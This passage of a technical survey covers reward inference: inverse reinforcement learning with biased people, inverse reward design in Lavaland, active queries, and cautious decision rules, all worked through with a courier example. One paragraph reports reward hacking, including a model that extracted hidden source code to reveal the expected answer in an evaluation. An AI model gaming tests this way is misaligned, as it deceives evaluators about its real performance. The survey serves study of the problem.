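| How many steps ahead the driver planned | Log loss | Equivalent probability of the true reward |
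|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.690 | 50% |
| 5 | 0.824 | 44% |
| 7 | 1.383 | 25% |

Drivers who planned 7 steps ahead merged in much the same way whatever they wanted, so the agent learned almost nothing about their preferences. Drivers who planned only 3 or 5 steps ahead left the road to overtake if they cared enough about speed, which revealed that preference.

The benefit disappears if the agent has the wrong model. When it treated people with systematic biases as noisily rational, its conclusions could be worse than if it had ignored their behaviour and kept its prior probabilities. But the model didn't have to be exact. In many cases, an agent that knew the type of bias but not its strength did much better than one that assumed noisy rationality. The agent also did better when it assumed a short planning horizon for someone who discounted the future too steeply. For the courier, this suggests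 that an agent should allow for present bias even if nobody has measured hers.

Chan and colleagues suggest training people to act short-sightedly when they demonstrate a task. That might work for merging, where a teacher can describe the bias they want, but it would be harder when the agent is only watching someone go about her life.

### Learning the behaviour model from data

An agent could learn how people plan instead of choosing a bias from a list. In *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases for Reward Inference*, Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019) trained a neural network to represent the demonstrator's planning algorithm. Learning the planner could give a better reward than assuming the wrong bias, but a neural network plans less accurately than an exact algorithm, and this loss in accuracy far outweighed the benefit of learning. They concluded that, for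 the foreseeable future, agents would need to combine learning from data with what researchers already know about human biases. Chan and colleagues note that the loss came from the network's brittleness, so better networks might reduce it. Even with better networks, agents would still need normative assumptions.

*Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) trains a model, without an explicit planner, on examples of behaviour for which the reward is already known. The model then predicts the reward behind new behaviour, which can be clumsy or even a gesture meant to communicate a goal instead of achieving it. With enough examples, and under mild assumptions, the predictions become as good as the data allow. The normative assumptions come from the known rewards, which determine what behaviour counts as a mistake.

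In a simulation the programmer knows the reward, but with real people, researchers have to find out what they wanted in the training examples. Chan and colleagues explain that this is hard because people's reports of their own rewards may be biased, and a model trained on biased reports will learn to reproduce the bias. If the courier says that she never wants pastries and the researchers believe her, the model will learn to treat every pastry she buys as a lapse.

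Some people choose badly only because they are still learning. A courier new to a town takes poor routes at first, and an agent that gave her early trips the same weight as later ones would wrongly infer that she prefers those routes. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) replaces the assumption that the demonstrator is nearly optimal with an assumption about how she improves. In one version, her behaviour gradually approaches noisy rationality. In the other, she is a "no-regret" learner, meaning that the average reward she loses per choice, compared with the best fixed strategy in hindsight, shrinks towards zero. The paper proves guarantees for some methods of inferring her reward and shows that in other cases no guarantee is possible.

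Suppose the agent makes the no-regret assumption and knows that the courier's total loss over T trips is at most 10√T minutes. After 100 trips her average loss is at most 1 minute per trip, so the agent can reject any reward under which she would have lost more than that on average. After 10,000 trips the limit is 0.1 minutes. The agent doesn't need to know how she learns or which early trips were mistakes. But it must assume that she is getting better at achieving what she wants, because a courier getting steadily better at minimising −R would leave the same records as one getting better at maximising R.

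### Values that depend on one another

All these methods try to recover a single reward function. *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* (2025) objects that simple utility functions leave out how a person's values depend on one another. People care about much more than their actions show, so a machine has to predict most of their values from a small sample. The paper argues that a machine can do this because people's values have a rational structure, which lets it infer some values from others as well as from behaviour.

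Suppose the agent has correctly learned that the courier will walk 8 extra minutes to avoid the dark. A penalty of 8 for darkness doesn't include her reason, so the agent can't use it to predict what else she will dislike. If she is afraid of tripping, she will probably dislike icy steps in daylight too, but if she is afraid of robbery, she may dislike an empty car park.

IRL can represent some of this structure. A reward for not getting hurt, together with her beliefs about where people trip, would make her avoid both darkness and ice. So the objection is stronger against rewards built from surface features, such as "unlit", than against reward functions in general. But the agent can't tell from her route records which deeper value explains the 8 minutes, so it needs a model of how people reason from one value to another.

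An agent can be wrong about what a person values as well as about how she chooses. If it knows that a courier values her health, it might infer that she wants to avoid the bakery. If she keeps buying pastries, the agent has to decide whether she is failing to act on her values or values her health less than it thought.

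## Inverse reward design: reading a written reward as evidence

People can also tell an agent what they want by writing a reward function, but they usually write it with particular situations in mind. Suppose a dispatcher sets up a route planner in July, with a reward of −1 per minute and −8 for each use of a path. She checks its routes, and they are all sensible. In January the pond freezes, and the planner sends the courier across the ice, because that is the quickest route and the reward has no penalty for ice.

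Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, propose that an agent should treat a written reward as evidence of what its designer wants, and interpret it in the context in which she wrote it. The dispatcher's reward is good evidence about paths and minutes in July but no evidence about ice, because a reward with a penalty of 100 for ice would have produced the same July routes. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare this to how people understand speech. "Some of the apples are red" usually suggests that not all of them are, because a speaker who meant all of them would have said so.

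Inverse reward design was meant to prevent two kinds of failure. Negative side effects occur when the designer leaves something that matters out of the reward, such as the ice. Reward hacking occurs when the agent scores highly without doing what the designer intended, like a boat in a racing game that went round in circles collecting points and never finished the race. Current agents still pursue the literal score. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, detected cheating by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at a higher rate than by any other public model it had tested in the same setup. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer.

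### The reward design problem and its inverse

Satinder Singh and colleagues defined the reward design problem in 2010. It has four parts:

- The true reward, r\*, which the designer knows only implicitly.
- The training environment, an MDP without a reward, in which she expects the agent to work.
- The set of proxy rewards that she could write.
- The agent model, which gives the probability of each trajectory when the agent has a given proxy in a given environment.

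The designer's task is to choose the proxy reward that leads the agent to earn the highest true reward in the training environment. Singh's group studied agents with limited abilities, which can sometimes do better with a reward that differs from the designer's own. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues instead assume that the designer makes mistakes.

In inverse reward design (IRD), the agent infers the true reward, r\*, from the proxy the designer wrote. It also knows the training environment, the set of proxies and the agent model, and has a prior over possible true rewards. IRL infers the reward from observed behaviour.

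### Deriving the posterior

Let the reward be a weighted sum of features, with weights w for a possible true reward and w̃ for the proxy. Let μ(w̃) be the average feature counts of the behaviour that the proxy produces in training. By the true reward, this behaviour is worth w · μ(w̃). The designer is noisily rational about which reward to write, so

P(w̃ | w) = exp(β w · μ(w̃)) / Z(w), where Z(w) = Σ exp(β w · μ(w′)).

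The sum covers every proxy w′ that she could have written, and β measures how good she is at designing rewards. Bayes' rule then gives the posterior over true rewards:

P(w | w̃) is proportional to P(w) × exp(β w · μ(w̃)) / Z(w).

In the running example of Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, an engineer, Alice, designs a reward for a robot that must reach a target. She expects it to meet grass and dirt, but it later meets lava. To apply the formula, suppose that the training map offers two routes, one over 4 squares of grass and one over 6 squares of dirt. Alice's true reward subtracts 1 for every square, for the time it takes. It may also subtract a further 1 for each square of grass, and a further 10 for each square of lava. Either penalty may be present or absent, so there are four possible true rewards, and she can write any of them as her proxy. She writes the one that penalises grass but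 not lava. For simplicity, assume that the robot always takes the best route according to its proxy, and that β = 1.

Both proxies that penalise grass send the robot over the dirt, and the other two send it over the grass. If Alice minds grass, the dirt route is worth −6 to her and the grass route −8. Each proxy that leads to the dirt is then e² ≈ 7.4 times as likely as each one that leads to the grass, with probabilities of about 44% and 6% respectively. If she doesn't mind grass, these percentages are reversed.

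| Possible true reward | Prior | Probability of writing this proxy | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minds grass, not lava | 25% | 44% | 44% |
| Minds grass and lava | 25% | 44% | 44% |
| Minds neither | 25% | 6% | 6% |
| Minds lava, not grass | 25% | 6% | 6% |

The probability that she minds grass has risen from 50% to 88%, while the probability that she minds lava is still 50%. No route in training crosses lava, so the formula multiplies the lava weight by a count of zero in the numerator and in every term of Z(w). The proxy therefore provides no evidence about lava, and the posterior on its weight equals the prior. This assumes that the prior treats the weights as independent. If the agent initially believed that people who dislike grass tend to dislike lava, learning about grass would also change its estimate for lava.

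The same arithmetic can make the agent ignore a deliberate warning. If Alice had thought of lava and written a penalty of 10 for it on purpose, the posterior would be identical. Her warning counts only if the agent's model of the training environment includes the situation she is warning about.

### Two ways to approximate the normalising constant

The agent can't leave out Z(w), the normalising constant. The dirt route is worth −6 to Alice whether or not she minds grass, so the numerator is the same in both cases. The agent gets evidence that she minds grass because, if she didn't, the grass route would have been better for her, and she could have written a proxy that produced it.

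With four proxies, Z(w) has four terms. But if the weights can be any numbers, there are infinitely many proxies, and the agent has to solve a planning problem to find out how it would behave under each one. Z(w) also differs for every possible true reward, so the agent has to compute it many times. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tried two ways of approximating it.

One is to draw a limited number of proxies at random, solve the planning problem for each, and add up their terms. They found that it helped to include the candidate true reward w in its own sum:

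Ẑ(w) = exp(β w · μ(w)) + Σ exp(β w · μ(wᵢ)).

Without the extra term, the sample might contain no behaviour that is good according to w. Alice's proxy would then look too good by comparison, and the inference would give w too high a probability.

The other approximation replaces the comparison with other proxies by a comparison with other trajectories, ξ:

Z(w) ≈ ( Σ exp(w · φ(ξ)) )^β.

This gives the same posterior as maximum entropy IRL would after β demonstrations with average feature counts μ(w̃). The agent works out what the proxy would have made it do in training, then updates as if Alice had demonstrated this behaviour β times. The more it trusts her as a designer, the more demonstrations it counts. In the example, β = 1, so it counts one walk over the dirt, which again gives a probability of 88% that she minds grass. The two approximations don't always agree this closely.

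### Lavaland

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested IRD in Lavaland, a grid with four kinds of terrain: target, dirt, grass and lava. The training maps were 70% dirt and 30% grass. The test maps were 66.5% dirt, 28.5% grass and 5% lava. The researchers measured how often the robot entered lava when it maximised the proxy literally and when it used IRD. The IRD robot planned for the worst case among rewards sampled from its posterior, which is one of several ways to act on an uncertain reward.

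In the simplest version, the robot has a separate feature for each terrain, including lava. It can recognise lava but has no evidence about whether lava is good or bad. The literal robot goes through the lava if that is the shortest way, while the IRD robot goes round it.

A second version models reward hacking with two sensors, each of which identifies the terrain. They always agree in training, but on the test maps lava looks like the target to one sensor and like grass to the other. Suppose the target is worth 1 and grass −0.2, and the proxy relies entirely on the sensor that mistakes lava for the target. The proxy then scores a lava square at 1. A reward that relied on the other sensor would have produced the same behaviour in training, but it scores that square at −0.2. The real target scores 1 under both rewards, so a cautious robot goes there.

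The courier's records have the same problem with grass and darkness. IRD can't determine which of two correlated features matters, but the agent at least keeps both possibilities open. The robot also avoids the lava without learning that lava is dangerous. It would avoid a second target just as carefully if the sensors gave conflicting readings about it.

In the most realistic versions, the robot has no feature for lava. Each square gives it 50 numbers, drawn from a distribution that depends on the terrain, and Alice has forgotten that lava might exist. She wants to give 1 for the target, 0.1 for dirt and −0.2 for grass. The researchers tried two ways of turning this into a proxy:

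- **Raw observations.** A linear regression learns to predict these rewards directly from the 50 numbers, using 1,000 examples of the three familiar terrains.
- **Classifier features.** A classifier first labels each square as target, dirt or grass, and the proxy then gives each label its reward.

IRD worked well with raw observations, giving results much like those with a feature for each terrain. Many sets of 50 weights give roughly the right rewards to three kinds of terrain, and some of them penalise lava heavily. The posterior includes these weights, so the robot avoids lava even though nobody had lava in mind when they wrote the reward.

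Classifier features were much harder for every method. The classifier can only label a lava square as target, dirt or grass, so on a map with many lava squares it is fairly likely to label at least one as the target. A literal robot may then head for that square. The IRD robot also has to find a linear reward on the raw numbers that fits behaviour planned with the labels, and work out how uncertain that reward is. This is difficult because the labels are not a linear function of the raw numbers.

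These experiments show that the inference can produce useful caution when its assumptions hold. A program generated the proxies, so the experiments don't show whether real designers make the kind of mistakes the model predicts.

### What the inference assumes

IRD needs the true reward, or something close to it, to be among the rewards the agent considers. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that this condition can fail if the agent represents terrain by its colour. Suppose lava is red, grass is green and the target is yellow, and the reward is a weighted sum of the amounts of red, green and blue light. Yellow light is red plus green, so the target's reward must equal lava's plus grass's. No reward of this form can penalise both lava and grass and still favour the target.

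The agent also needs an accurate record of the training environment, which is as important as the reward itself. Suppose it wrongly believes that Alice's map had a 3-square shortcut through lava. Her proxy has no penalty for lava, so the robot would have taken the shortcut in training. The agent would treat this as strong evidence that she doesn't mind lava. In the example above, the probability that she minds it would fall from 50% to less than one in a billion, and the robot would walk into lava.

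The model of the designer is also simple. It treats her errors as random and independent, but a dispatcher who never walks the routes may underestimate hills every time she writes a reward. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues planned to study such systematic errors. They also expected that asking the designer follow-up questions would be essential, and most later work on IRD is about what to ask her.

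### A separate reward for each environment

Designers often struggle to find one reward that works everywhere, because a change that fixes the robot's behaviour in one environment spoils it in another. Ratner, Hadfield-Menell and Dragan (2018), in *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer*, let the designer write a separate reward for each environment and use IRD to combine them. If the rewards are independent given the true one, the agent can multiply their likelihoods:

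P(w | w̃₁, …, w̃ₙ) is proportional to P(w) × P(w̃₁ | w) × … × P(w̃ₙ | w).

Suppose the dispatcher writes one reward for a flat town with a park and another for a hilly town without one. The first has a penalty of 8 for paths and 0 for hills, and the second has 0 for paths and 5 for hills. Averaging them would give penalties of 4 for paths and 2.5 for hills, which is wrong for both towns. With IRD, the zeros have no effect because the flat town provides no evidence about hills and the hilly town provides none about paths, so the agent can learn about paths from the first reward and about hills from the second.

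Ratner and colleagues tested this with 30 people who designed rewards for a grid world and 60 who designed them for a simulated robot arm that had to move around a person and a vase. Each person set the weights with sliders, once for each environment separately and once for all the environments together. Writing separate rewards took 51.4% less time on average, and the combined result had 69.8% less regret in new environments. Part of this advantage could have come from the inference alone, so the researchers also applied IRD to the single reward that people had written for all the environments. IRD improved that reward, but the separate rewards still did better.

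In follow-up experiments in the grid world, the method's advantage was clearest when each environment contained three or four of the five kinds of terrain. When every environment contained all five, people had to balance them all at once whichever method they used, and the two methods performed about the same.

In all these studies, the researchers showed people the path the robot should take and asked them to find weights that produced it. Real designers also have to decide which path is right. The independence assumption is questionable too, because if a dispatcher underestimates hills in five towns, the agent will count that one mistake as five separate pieces of evidence.

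### Asking about second-best behaviour

A designer's final reward shows which behaviour she likes best in training, but little about how she would rank the rest. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (Mindermann, Shah and colleagues, 2018) illustrates this with a program that buys flights. Alice wants cheap flights, but she would pay $5 to avoid a stopover and $3 to avoid flying overnight. In training, the best option is a $7 non-stop daytime flight. She adjusts the reward until the program picks that flight, but doesn't notice that she forgot to penalise overnight flights, and the program later buys one.

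In their method, active IRD, she is given a small set of reward functions and chooses the one she would use if she had to pick. After each answer, the agent updates its posterior with the IRD formula. In the flight example, one reward would lead the agent to buy a $6 overnight flight and the other an $8 daytime one. She would normally reject both rewards, but she prefers the one that leads to the $8 flight. If the flights are otherwise alike, avoiding an overnight flight must be worth more than $2 to her.

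Small sets can reveal more in the long run than one large set. A perfectly reliable designer who chooses the best of 10 rewards gives one of 10 possible answers. If she compares them in pairs instead, the agent can eventually learn her complete ranking, which is one of 3,628,800. Small sets also make Z(w) easy to compute, because it now covers only the rewards in the question.

The agent chooses the question with the largest expected information gain:

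gain = H(answer) − average of H(answer | true reward),

where H is entropy and the average is over the agent's current posterior. Suppose the agent thinks that avoiding an overnight flight is equally likely to be worth $1 or $3 to Alice. If she has to choose between the $6 and $8 flights, her answer depends on which it is, so a reliable answer gives the agent one bit, the most that any question with two possible answers can provide. If she has to choose between two identical flights, her answer is just as hard to predict, but it would be equally unpredictable if the agent knew her true reward. The two terms cancel, and the gain is zero.

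Mindermann and colleagues also tried feature queries, in which the designer sets the weights of one or a few features and the agent fixes the rest at informative values. The designer could set the weights with sliders and watch how the behaviour changes.

They tested both kinds of question with simulated designers, on a choice among 100 flights with 20 features and on a grid with 20 objects that a robot should approach or avoid. Asking for the best of all 10,000 candidate rewards gave better results at first, but after as few as five questions, small sets led to less regret in new environments, even when the agent picked the sets at random. Choosing them by information gain helped further. The questions could also be simpler than the reward the agent was trying to learn. In one test, the true reward depended on hundreds of interactions between features, and the agent learned it from questions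 about weighted sums.

Mindermann and colleagues acknowledge that active IRD still can't find the weight of a feature that never occurs in training. If the training map has no lava, the posterior over lava's weight will equal the prior no matter how many rewards Alice compares.

### Choosing the next environment

The agent can fill such gaps by changing the environment that it shows the designer. He and Dragan (2021), in *Assisted Robust Reward Design*, start from how engineers usually work. They write a reward, eventually find a situation in which it fails, revise it and carry on, sometimes after the system is already in use. He and Dragan's method looks for those situations in advance:

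1. The designer writes a reward for the current environments.
2. The agent updates its posterior with the IRD formula.
3. It samples possible new environments and estimates how much it would learn from a reward written for each.
4. It shows the designer the most informative one, and she revises her reward.

In Alice's case, the agent is certain about minutes and fairly sure about grass, but knows nothing about lava. A map with a shortcut through lava would therefore be among the most informative, because her revised reward would show whether she minds crossing lava.

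He and Dragan tested the method on a simulated car that had to merge into the leftmost lane among other cars and traffic cones. With simulated designers, it reduced regret faster than showing random environments or the most crowded ones. The current reward often failed in the environments it chose, although the method doesn't search for failures directly. In one, the car crashed on a road with only two other cars, a failure that a designer who tested only heavy traffic would have missed.

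Fourteen robotics experts from the researchers' institution then designed rewards for the same task. He and Dragan had no true reward to compare these with, so they counted how often the car broke any of seven rules, such as not colliding and staying on the road. The rewards designed with their method led to the fewest violations. The experts judged some environments to be among the most troublesome even though the car broke none of the rules in them, for instance because it narrowly missed another car. Searching only for rule violations would not have found these environments.

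The method needs a simulator and a collection of environments that covers the situations the system will meet in use. If nobody included lava in the collection, the agent can't propose a map that contains it. The method also takes a lot of computation, because the agent has to solve a planning problem for every sampled reward in every candidate environment. With 1,000 rewards and 100 environments, that is 100,000 planning problems per question.

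*Risk-Averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design* (Liampas, 2023) instead collects environments while the agent is in use. Once there is a batch, the agent chooses one set of candidate rewards, and the designer picks the best one for each environment. A terrain that nobody anticipated can then be included in the inference after the agent first encounters it. Until it is included, the agent relies on cautious planning.

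In simulations on a 12 × 12 grid, a program that knew the true reward answered the agent's questions. Questions about a single environment brought the agent close to the best performance after about 50 answers, but it never fully identified the true reward. With batches of environments, it identified the true reward after 10 to 30 answers, counting each environment separately, or about 40 when every batch introduced new features. Liampas also tried asking for one answer per batch, which would save the designer a lot of work, but the agent stayed uncertain because a reward that is best in one environment may be the worst in another.

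### Related methods from 2025 and 2026

More recent papers share parts of this approach. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) models the true reward as unknown to the agent and the proxy as an approximation of it. In *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026) choose environments to reduce uncertainty about the reward, as He and Dragan do, but ask for demonstrations instead of written rewards. The agent goes through all the available environments to get a reliable estimate before it starts choosing among them. Their guarantee on how well the reward transfers applies to any transition model, and it improves with more data at a rate that doesn't depend on the number of available environments.

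*A Framework for Designing Reward Functions* (2026) uses people's comparisons to narrow down the weights of a linear reward. Whereas IRD gives each set of weights a probability, the framework keeps every set consistent with people's answers, so it doesn't need a normalising constant. It also derives the features from people's stated objectives, which is meant to prevent reward hacking.

Hatgis-Kessell and Bhamidipaty (2025), in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, keep the written reward and add a transition-dependent correction, which the agent learns from people's comparisons of trajectories. A reward that leads to very bad behaviour may be wrong about only a few transitions, so this can take far fewer comparisons than learning a reward from scratch. On a set of tasks designed to provoke reward hacking, the method consistently did better than both learning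 from scratch and other ways of modifying the written reward. The dispatcher could keep her July reward and teach the planner a penalty for ice by comparing a route across the pond with one around it.

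## Choosing an action when several rewards remain possible

An agent often has to act while several rewards still fit its evidence. Suppose the town puts lamps along a grass path that is 4 minutes quicker for the courier than the road. The agent thinks there is a 40% chance that she minds grass. If she does, the discomfort is as bad for her as 8 extra minutes, so the path is worse than the road by the equivalent of 4 minutes. Otherwise she minds only the dark, and the path is better by 4 minutes. The agent has to choose a route before it can learn more.

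### Maximising expected reward

The usual rule is to pick the option with the highest expected reward. Here that is the path, whose expected reward is higher by 0.6 × 4 − 0.4 × 4 = 0.8.

An agent that follows this rule acts as if it had no uncertainty. To see why, let d(s, a) be the expected number of times that a policy takes action a in state s, with later times discounted. The policy's total reward under a reward function r is the sum of d(s, a) r(s, a) over all states and actions. If the agent gives probability pᵢ to each candidate reward rᵢ, the policy's expected total is

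Σᵢ pᵢ Σ d(s, a) rᵢ(s, a) = Σ d(s, a) r̄(s, a), where r̄(s, a) = Σᵢ pᵢ rᵢ(s, a).

The right-hand side is the policy's total under the single reward r̄, the average of the candidates. Every policy gets the same score on both sides, so the best policy is also the same. The step works because d depends only on the policy and the transition model, which don't change with the candidate. It would fail if the agent could learn about the reward while acting, because its later actions would then depend on which candidate was true.

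For the courier, r̄ has a penalty of 3.2 for grass and 4.8 for darkness. An agent certain of these penalties would also rate the lit path 0.8 better than the road.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that this rule ignores the uncertainty that inverse reward design produces. For example, the dispatcher's July reward gave the agent no evidence about ice. If the agent's prior over the penalty for ice is centred on zero, the average penalty is zero, and the planner sends the courier across the pond, as it did under the literal reward.

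If the agent's probabilities are right, maximising expected reward gives the person at least as much reward on average as any other rule. The case for caution is that these probabilities, which depend on a prior and a model of the person's behaviour, are often wrong, and optimisation magnifies the effect of any error in them.

### Rules that give more weight to bad cases

A cautious agent replaces the average with a lower figure. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, derive several common ways of doing this from one formula:

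cautious value = −τ log Σᵢ pᵢ exp(−rᵢ/τ).

The formula describes an imaginary opponent who can shift probability towards the candidates under which an option is bad, but incurs a penalty set by τ for doing so. If τ is very large, the opponent changes nothing and the agent uses the mean. If τ is close to 0, there is almost no penalty and only the worst case counts. The agent takes the lit path when τ is above about 9.9, because the path's cautious value compared with the road is then positive. Below that, it takes the road.

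When the possible rewards follow a bell curve, the formula reduces to the mean minus the variance divided by 2τ. This simpler formula can penalise variance too much when the rewards don't follow a bell curve. At τ = 1, it gives the lit path a value of −6.9, although the path's reward can't be lower than −4. The full formula gives −3.1.

Reversing both minus signs in the formula gives an optimistic value, which is higher than the mean. Hahami and colleagues derive this version from a Bayesian treatment of control, so caution doesn't follow from uncertainty alone, and someone has to choose it.

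Brown, Niekum and Petrik (2020), in *Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning*, use a measure from finance called conditional value at risk (CVaR). It is the average over the worst cases that make up a chosen share of the probability. For the lit path, the worst half consists of the 40% in which the courier minds grass and another 10% in which she doesn't, so the CVaR is (0.4 × −4 + 0.1 × 4) / 0.5 = −2.4. Their method, BROIL, finds the policy that maximises

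λ × mean + (1 − λ) × CVaR,

where λ is between 0 and 1. If the agent looks at the worst 5% of cases, the lit path's CVaR is −4, and the agent takes the path only if λ is above 5/6.

An older measure, value at risk, is the cut-off for the worst 5% of cases. It doesn't reflect how bad those cases are, and finding the policy that maximises it is NP-hard. Linear programming can efficiently find the best policy for BROIL in problems with thousands of states, and *Policy Gradient Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning* (2021) extends the method to continuous states and actions.

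In one of Brown and colleagues' tests, an agent decided when to replace the parts of ageing machines. It had 2,000 sampled rewards, in which leaving a machine alone was usually cheap but occasionally very expensive, especially for old machines. With λ = 1, the agent never replaced anything. With λ = 0, it always replaced parts in the last of four stages of ageing and sometimes in the two stages before. With values of λ in between, it gave up a little average reward for much better results in the worst 1% of cases. The test measured these results on the sampled rewards themselves, so it shows the trade-off when the agent's probabilities are right.

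### Why a cautious rule needs a reference point

The calculations above scored the path relative to the road, which was fixed at 0. If the agent instead fixes the path at 0, the road scores +4 with probability 0.4 and −4 with probability 0.6. An agent that looks only at the worst case then takes the path, because the road could score −4. The courier's preferences are the same in both calculations.

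| Rule | With the road as reference point | With the path as reference point |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | Path, by 0.8 | Path, by 0.8 |
| Cautious value, τ = 5 | Road, by 0.7 | Path, by 2.1 |
| CVaR, worst half | Road, by 2.4 | Path, by 4 |
| Worst case | Road, by 4 | Path, by 4 |
| Minimax regret | Tie | Tie |

Changing the reference point for a candidate reward adds the same constant to that candidate's reward for every route. This shifts every route's mean by the same amount, so the same route still has the highest mean. But the worst-case rule compares the path under one candidate with the road under another, so adding a constant to only one of those candidates can reverse the result. Her choices can't determine the constant, because they reveal only differences in reward between her options.

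A programmer can set the reference point without noticing. Suppose the lit path takes 10 minutes and the road 14, and one candidate reward has a penalty of 8 for grass while the other has a penalty of 8 for darkness. The road is worth −14 under both candidates, and the path is worth −18 under the first and −10 under the second, so the worst-case rule picks the road. If the programmer replaces the penalty for grass with a bonus of 8 for paving, the first candidate still expresses the same preference between the two routes. But the path is now worth −10 under both candidates, and the road is worth −6 under the first and −14 under the second, so the rule picks the path.

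Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tried three reference points in Lavaland:

- **The starting state.** Every candidate gives the starting state a reward of zero. When the agent is very uncertain, it tends to stay where it is.
- **Behaviour in training.** Every candidate gives zero to the average features that the written reward would have produced in training. When the agent is very uncertain, it tries to reproduce what is familiar.
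- **Other trajectories.** The agent compares each trajectory with how much reward is available under the same candidate. This favours trajectories that do relatively well whichever candidate is true.

Behaviour in training worked best. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues think this is because the test maps were similar to the training maps, so the robot could usually find a route like the ones it knew. They expect the best choice to depend on the situation. Staying put, for example, is a poor default for a courier carrying medicine.

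BROIL can also use the demonstrator as a reference point, by applying the mean and CVaR to the difference between the agent's reward and the demonstrator's. Brown and colleagues tried this on a small grid of white and red cells. The agent saw one demonstration, which kept to white cells, but from some cells the quickest way to the exit crossed red ones. With λ = 0 and the demonstrator as its reference point, the agent avoided all the red cells. Without that reference point, it took a short cut through a red cell, because some of the possible rewards penalised white cells almost as much as red ones.

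### Minimax regret

Minimax regret compares each option with the best one available under the same candidate, so no one has to choose a reference point. Lazzati and Metelli recommend it for planning when the agent knows which rewards fit the evidence but has no probabilities for them. For an option x and a reward r,

regret(x, r) = (max over x′ of r(x′)) − r(x).

The agent picks the option with the smallest maximum regret across all the candidate rewards. Adding a constant to a candidate reward r changes both terms of the regret equally, so the constant cancels out.

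For the lit path, the rule ranks the two choices equally. The regret is 4 if the agent picks the path and she minds grass, or if it picks the road and she doesn't. The rule ignores the fact that the second case is more likely. An agent that can choose at random does better by tossing a coin, which has an expected regret of 2 under either candidate.

Lazzati and Metelli warn that even the smallest worst-case regret may be too large to accept. The agent then needs more feedback, or its users have to settle for a weaker guarantee.

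Under this rule, adding an option that the agent rejects can change which of the others it picks. Suppose a third route follows two lit grass paths and is 6 minutes quicker than the road. It is worse than the road by 10 if she minds grass and better by 6 if she doesn't. The road's largest regret rises from 4 to 6, while the single path's stays at 4 and the new route's is 10. The agent therefore takes the single path, although it has learned nothing about her preferences from the new route.

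*Regret-based Reward Elicitation for Markov Decision Processes* (2012) applies minimax regret to MDPs with uncertain rewards. According to that paper, the statistician Leonard Savage suggested the rule without endorsing it. Computing the best policy under minimax regret is intractable in general, and *A Geometric Traversal Algorithm for Reward-Uncertain MDPs* (2012) is one attempt at a faster method.

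Regret can also help in training. In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025), agents trained on games in which a proxy goal nearly always agreed with the true one. Levels that separate the two goals cause high regret in an agent that pursues the proxy, so a method that selects levels for high regret trains the agent on more of them. In each game, this method produced agents that pursued the true goal even when such levels were too rare for ordinary random training to work. In the game Cheese in the Corner, the method worked when 1% of the levels separated the goals.

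### The worst case for a whole trip or for each step

An agent can apply the worst-case rule in two ways. It can look for the one candidate under which a whole trajectory ξ is worst, or take the worst candidate separately at each state sₜ along the way:

whole trajectory: max over ξ of (min over w of w · φ(ξ))

each step: max over ξ of Σ (min over w of w · φ(sₜ)).

The per-step rule is more cautious because it can add up penalties that no single candidate contains. Suppose a short cut crosses a lit grass path and then a dark paved alley, and the road takes 10 minutes longer. The courier dislikes either grass or the dark, and in either case the discomfort of the short cut is as bad for her as 8 extra minutes. She is therefore certain to be better off by the equivalent of 2 minutes if she takes it. The whole-trajectory rule picks the short cut, but the per-step rule counts both penalties, for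 a total of 16 minutes, and picks the road.

Even so, the rule for each step was substantially more robust in Lavaland. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues suspect this is because their robot used a sample of rewards instead of the full posterior. With the rule for each step, the penalties for lava and for another terrain can come from different sampled rewards, whereas the whole-trajectory rule needs a single sampled reward to represent the worst case for every terrain. Suppose each of three dangerous terrains has a severe penalty in one reward out of ten, independently of the others. A sample of 100 rewards will almost certainly include a severe penalty for each terrain, but the chance that it includes a reward that severely penalises all three is only about 10%.

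The step-by-step rule is also easier to plan with, because taking the lowest reward in each state gives an ordinary reward function. The whole-trajectory rule can't be split into a reward for each state, so the agent has to plan with linear programming.

### Good outcomes that caution rules out

An agent that avoids everything uncertain will also avoid good things that nobody foresaw. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a robot that avoids a giant pot of gold, and Brown and colleagues mention a driverless car that never merges onto a busy motorway.

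Liampas calls this problem "blindness to success" and found it in simulations. While the agents were unsure of the reward, they took very safe routes that earned much less, and under two of the cautious rules they tended to stay near the starting point. The loss disappeared once the agents had almost identified the reward. A mild penalty on variance worked better than one 100 times as strong, and better than using the worst of 10 or 100 sampled rewards for each state. Liampas also warns that with a strong enough penalty, an agent could choose an action it knows is harmful over one whose effects it is unsure about.

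The reward itself can reflect that walking into lava is more serious than missing a pot of gold, so this difference alone doesn't justify a separate cautious rule. If there is a 1% chance that crossing the ice brings the courier a penalty of 10,000, the average penalty is 100, and an agent that maximises expected reward will accept a detour of up to 100 minutes to avoid it. A separate cautious rule, such as looking at the worst case, helps if the agent gives too little probability to a candidate reward that includes the disaster, but not if no candidate includes it.

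Brown and colleagues respond that the degree of caution should match the stakes. A driverless car should treat an unfamiliar object in the road as a hazard, but a robot vacuum cleaner can carry on over an unfamiliar pattern on the floor. Someone must therefore set λ in advance by judging how bad a mistake could be. An agent that can wait could instead ask the designer, as in most later work on inverse reward design.

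### Learned reward models and limits on optimisation

Developers who train a language model on a learned reward usually limit how far it can move from a reference model, often the same model before reinforcement learning. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the standard objective, in which κ sets the strength of the limit:

expected reward − κ × KL(new model ‖ reference model).

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two models' probabilities for possible answers. The best policy π for a prompt x then gives each answer y a probability proportional to

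π_ref(y | x) × exp(r(x, y)/κ).

This cautious rule keeps the model close to the answers the reference model tends to give, whether an unusual answer would be worse or better.

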